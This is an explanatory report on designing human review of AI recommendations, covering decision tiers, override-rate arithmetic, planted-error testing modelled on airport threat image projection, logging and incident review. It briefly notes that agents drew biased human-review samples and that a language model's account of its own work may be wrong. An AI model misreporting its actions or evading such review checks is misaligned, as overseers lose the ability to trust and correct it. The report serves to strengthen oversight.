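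Fixed rules can reduce the risk of hidden failures by determining which cases go to a person. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested an agent that assesses whether two versions of a drug are equivalent. The agent reached the same decision as a fixed rule in all 14 simulated studies, including one in which the rule required it to stop and hand the study to a person. Fourteen cases are too few to show that the agent is reliable, so ordinary code should apply the rule wherever possible.

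A random sample of the remaining cases can reveal problems that the rules miss. The agent shouldn't draw the sample itself. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) includes experiments in which agents had to send about 0.5% or 1% of customer requests to human review at random, regardless of content. An ordinary random-number generator easily avoids the problem described in the paper's title.

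### Which decisions need which review

An organisation can't review every decision thoroughly, so it has to sort decisions in advance. The most useful criteria are whether a decision can be reversed, how severe its consequences could be and how much time is available. The following scheme is an example.

| Kind of decision | Example | Review | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to reverse | Quarantine an email attachment | A person checks a random sample each day | The action goes ahead, and a person can undo it |
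| Serious but reversible, with hours to decide | Redispatch power stations for tomorrow | One operator checks the plan against the loading table | The request goes to a named deputy, then to the shift manager |
| Severe and irreversible, with time to check | Strike a fixed target | Two people check it using separate sources | The request lapses and nothing happens |
| Severe, with only seconds to act | Relieve a line that is about to fail | Engineers approve an emergency response in advance | Automatic protection carries out that response |

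No human is in the loop for individual decisions in the top and bottom rows. People still choose the limits, and in the bottom row they also choose the emergency response.

The last column needs as much thought as the review itself. If silence counts as approval, a plan can go ahead without review. Counting silence as refusal is safer for a missile strike, but could cause a blackout on an overloaded grid. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand which outcome is less harmful. It should also run unannounced drills to check whether the deputy answers, and count unanswered requests, since a rising number suggests that staff have too much to do.

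Sorting can go wrong when an action is easy to undo but its effects are not. A security team can restore a doctor's suspended account within a minute, but if she needed it during an emergency, the delay may already have done harm. The system may also label a dangerous plan as routine. It is safer to sort by type of action, using ordinary code, and to put doubtful cases in the stricter class.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends that commanders use risk-based criteria to set when, where and in what context staff may use decision support. Mitchell and colleagues advise reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. Both recommendations are expert advice, and neither is based on a trial of a complete scheme.

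### What a 2% override rate means

Suppose reviewers override 2% of recommendations. The system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything unread. The override rate depends on three unknowns:

o = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Here *o* is the override rate. As in the veto condition, *p* is the share of wrong recommendations, while *h* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right ones that reviewers reject. If tests provide *h* and *f*, the organisation can work out *p*:

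p = (o − f) / (h − f)

The table applies this to an override rate of 2%, with reviewers wrongly rejecting 1% of sound recommendations.

| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | Flawed recommendations per 1,000 | Flawed recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 1 |
| 40% | 26 | 15 |
| 10% | 111 | 100 |

The same 2% can therefore mean one flawed approval or a hundred. Epidemiologists use this calculation to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The calculation becomes unreliable when *h* and *f* are close, because reviewers then barely distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

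### Planted errors at airports

An organisation can measure *h* directly by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

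Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had just under 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

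But scores on the planted images overstated how well screeners detect real objects. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones. The study supports using planted images to measure detection, but the airport had no comparison group without them, so the study doesn't prove that they improve detection.

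A fair score requires many planted errors. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to luck. Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula predicted it well:

new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of them. Doubling the number of images to 200 would raise the reliability to 1.4/1.7, or about 0.82. Researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test no longer distinguishes well between screeners, and managers should replace the easiest images.

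These numbers make the method impractical for people who review few recommendations. If 3% of recommendations contain planted errors, a reviewer who handles 1,000 a month will see 100 errors in a little over three months. A commander who approves five plans a week would need almost 13 years to see as many. For rare decisions, pooling results across a team or running exercises in a simulator works better.

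Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 of these images. After statistical correction, 34% contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of the threat. For AI recommendations, the organisation's own past mistakes are probably the best source of realistic errors.

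Planting errors in live work is safe only if nobody can carry them out. The program that executes plans must recognise each planted error and block it, even if someone approves it. In an emergency department, a false dose on the screen could be dangerous in the few seconds before the correction appears, so a hospital should use past cases or simulated patients instead.

The tests need supervision too. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, US airport managers must check screeners' planted-image scores every month and send those who miss the target for extra training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, also ran about 6,500 covert tests a year. Yet the GAO had to recommend that airports submit complete results and that the TSA analyse them nationally. A later GAO report noted that the TSA had found deficiencies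 in its own covert testing in 2015.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors for people who oversee AI agents to catch, and giving anyone who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't report a trial of this.

### Wrongful rejections and review time

An organisation that tests reviewers with planted errors needs to measure both the share of flaws they catch and the share of sound plans they reject, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. For the same reason, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out four outcomes of a check, since the item may be dangerous or harmless and the screener may flag it or let it pass.

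Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because the airport's records combined them with justified searches for things like large bottles of liquid. They suggest also inserting complete images of harmless bags. A hospital could mix in past cases where the recommended treatment was clearly right. It could also ask independent doctors to assess, without time pressure, a random sample of rejected recommendations.

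Review time is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when plans become more complex. Another warning sign is a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. An expert may have good reason to approve a simple plan quickly, so managers should compare these figures with the workload and the hour of the shift.

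Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever managers measure. If reviewers have to spend three minutes on each plan, some will leave it open for three minutes without reading it. The data is more useful for finding overloaded shifts than for ranking individuals.

### Comparing judgements made without the system

The organisation also needs to know what people would decide without the system. It can randomly assign some cases to people who don't see the recommendation, then compare their accuracy and time with those of people who do. Bono did this in his trial of Microsoft's phishing agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work as the control group, and both the agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations contributed to the improvement. Where withholding advice could harm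 someone, a second person can judge the case without seeing the recommendation while the normal process continues.

That comparison works best when the correct answer eventually becomes known. For choices between defensible options, an organisation can use the coin-flip method of Herdağdelen and colleagues. If reviewers judge independently, the gap between the two groups' choices should be close to zero. With 100 decisions for each preference, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points if people otherwise split evenly. A test of that size would easily detect the 72-point effect found in the trial with analysts but could miss a 10-point effect.

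The ethical problems are much greater in live work. The analysts' client was fictional, but a real hospital patient might receive a treatment because of a coin toss. That could be acceptable only under conditions like those of a clinical trial, with ethical approval, the patient's consent and independent experts who consider both treatments equally good. It is hard to imagine conditions that would make a coin toss acceptable for airstrikes.

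Changing only the order in which two equally good plans appear is a milder test. Replaying closed cases avoids most of the risk, though people may be less careful when nothing is at stake. Staff should know that such tests take place, as airport screeners do. If tests are secret and staff discover that the system sometimes presents arguments for a randomly chosen side, they may stop trusting it even when its reasons are good.

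### People who are able to refuse

Test results are of little use if reviewers have no time to act on them. Managers can protect review time by measuring how long a proper check takes, setting staff numbers to match, and slowing the flow of recommendations when people are absent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents. Airports rotate screeners between positions, usually after about 20 minutes at the X-ray screen. Buser and colleagues describe this practice but didn't test its effect.

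They also recommend regular practice without AI, which could slow the loss of skill described earlier. Neely warns that junior advisers may never learn to recognise a bad plan if agents do all the background analysis. One solution is to have everyone handle some cases without AI each month, which would also supply the comparison data. It would be safest to start with low-risk cases or a simulator.

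At least one reviewer of a severe decision should have data that the system didn't select. Otherwise, as the earlier calculation showed, a second reviewer adds little. That reviewer also shouldn't benefit from an approval, for example by earning a commission on each trade.

Reviewers must be able to refuse without penalty. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a twenty-minute form, staff will learn to approve. Asking for a short reason in both cases is fairer, and the flight-simulator experiment on accountability suggests this may make people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Managers should accept that some careful refusals will turn out to be unnecessary.

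CSET recommends formal examinations for operators involved in lethal decisions and regular recertification of the military units that use the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want commanders and technical staff, as well as operators, to be trained on the systems' failures. Neither proposal includes evidence of how many more errors trained people would catch.

### Records and incident review

*Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted programming, points out that an approval record can't prove that anyone weighed the alternatives independently. It proposes recording the alternatives and the person's reasons before she accepts the agent's recommendation, but didn't test this procedure.

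A useful log would contain:

- the exact plan, the version of the software and the data available at the time
- the options that the operator saw, their order and the weights behind it
- the options that the software discarded, with the reason for each
- which sources the operator opened and for how long
- her decision, her reasons and the eventual result

Ordinary code should write this log, because a language model's account of its own work may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking such accounts against the raw record of actions. Logged discarded options are especially valuable after an accident, because they help investigators tell whether the operator rejected a better plan or never saw it.

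CSET recommends that each military unit appoint an officer to document AI failures and user mistakes, much as the armed services already report accidents. Reviewers should include near misses and a random sample of approvals that seemed to go well, since a flawed plan can succeed by luck. They should trace each error to the step where it began and find out whether anyone noticed it earlier. A flaw that the staff missed can then become one of the next month's planted errors.
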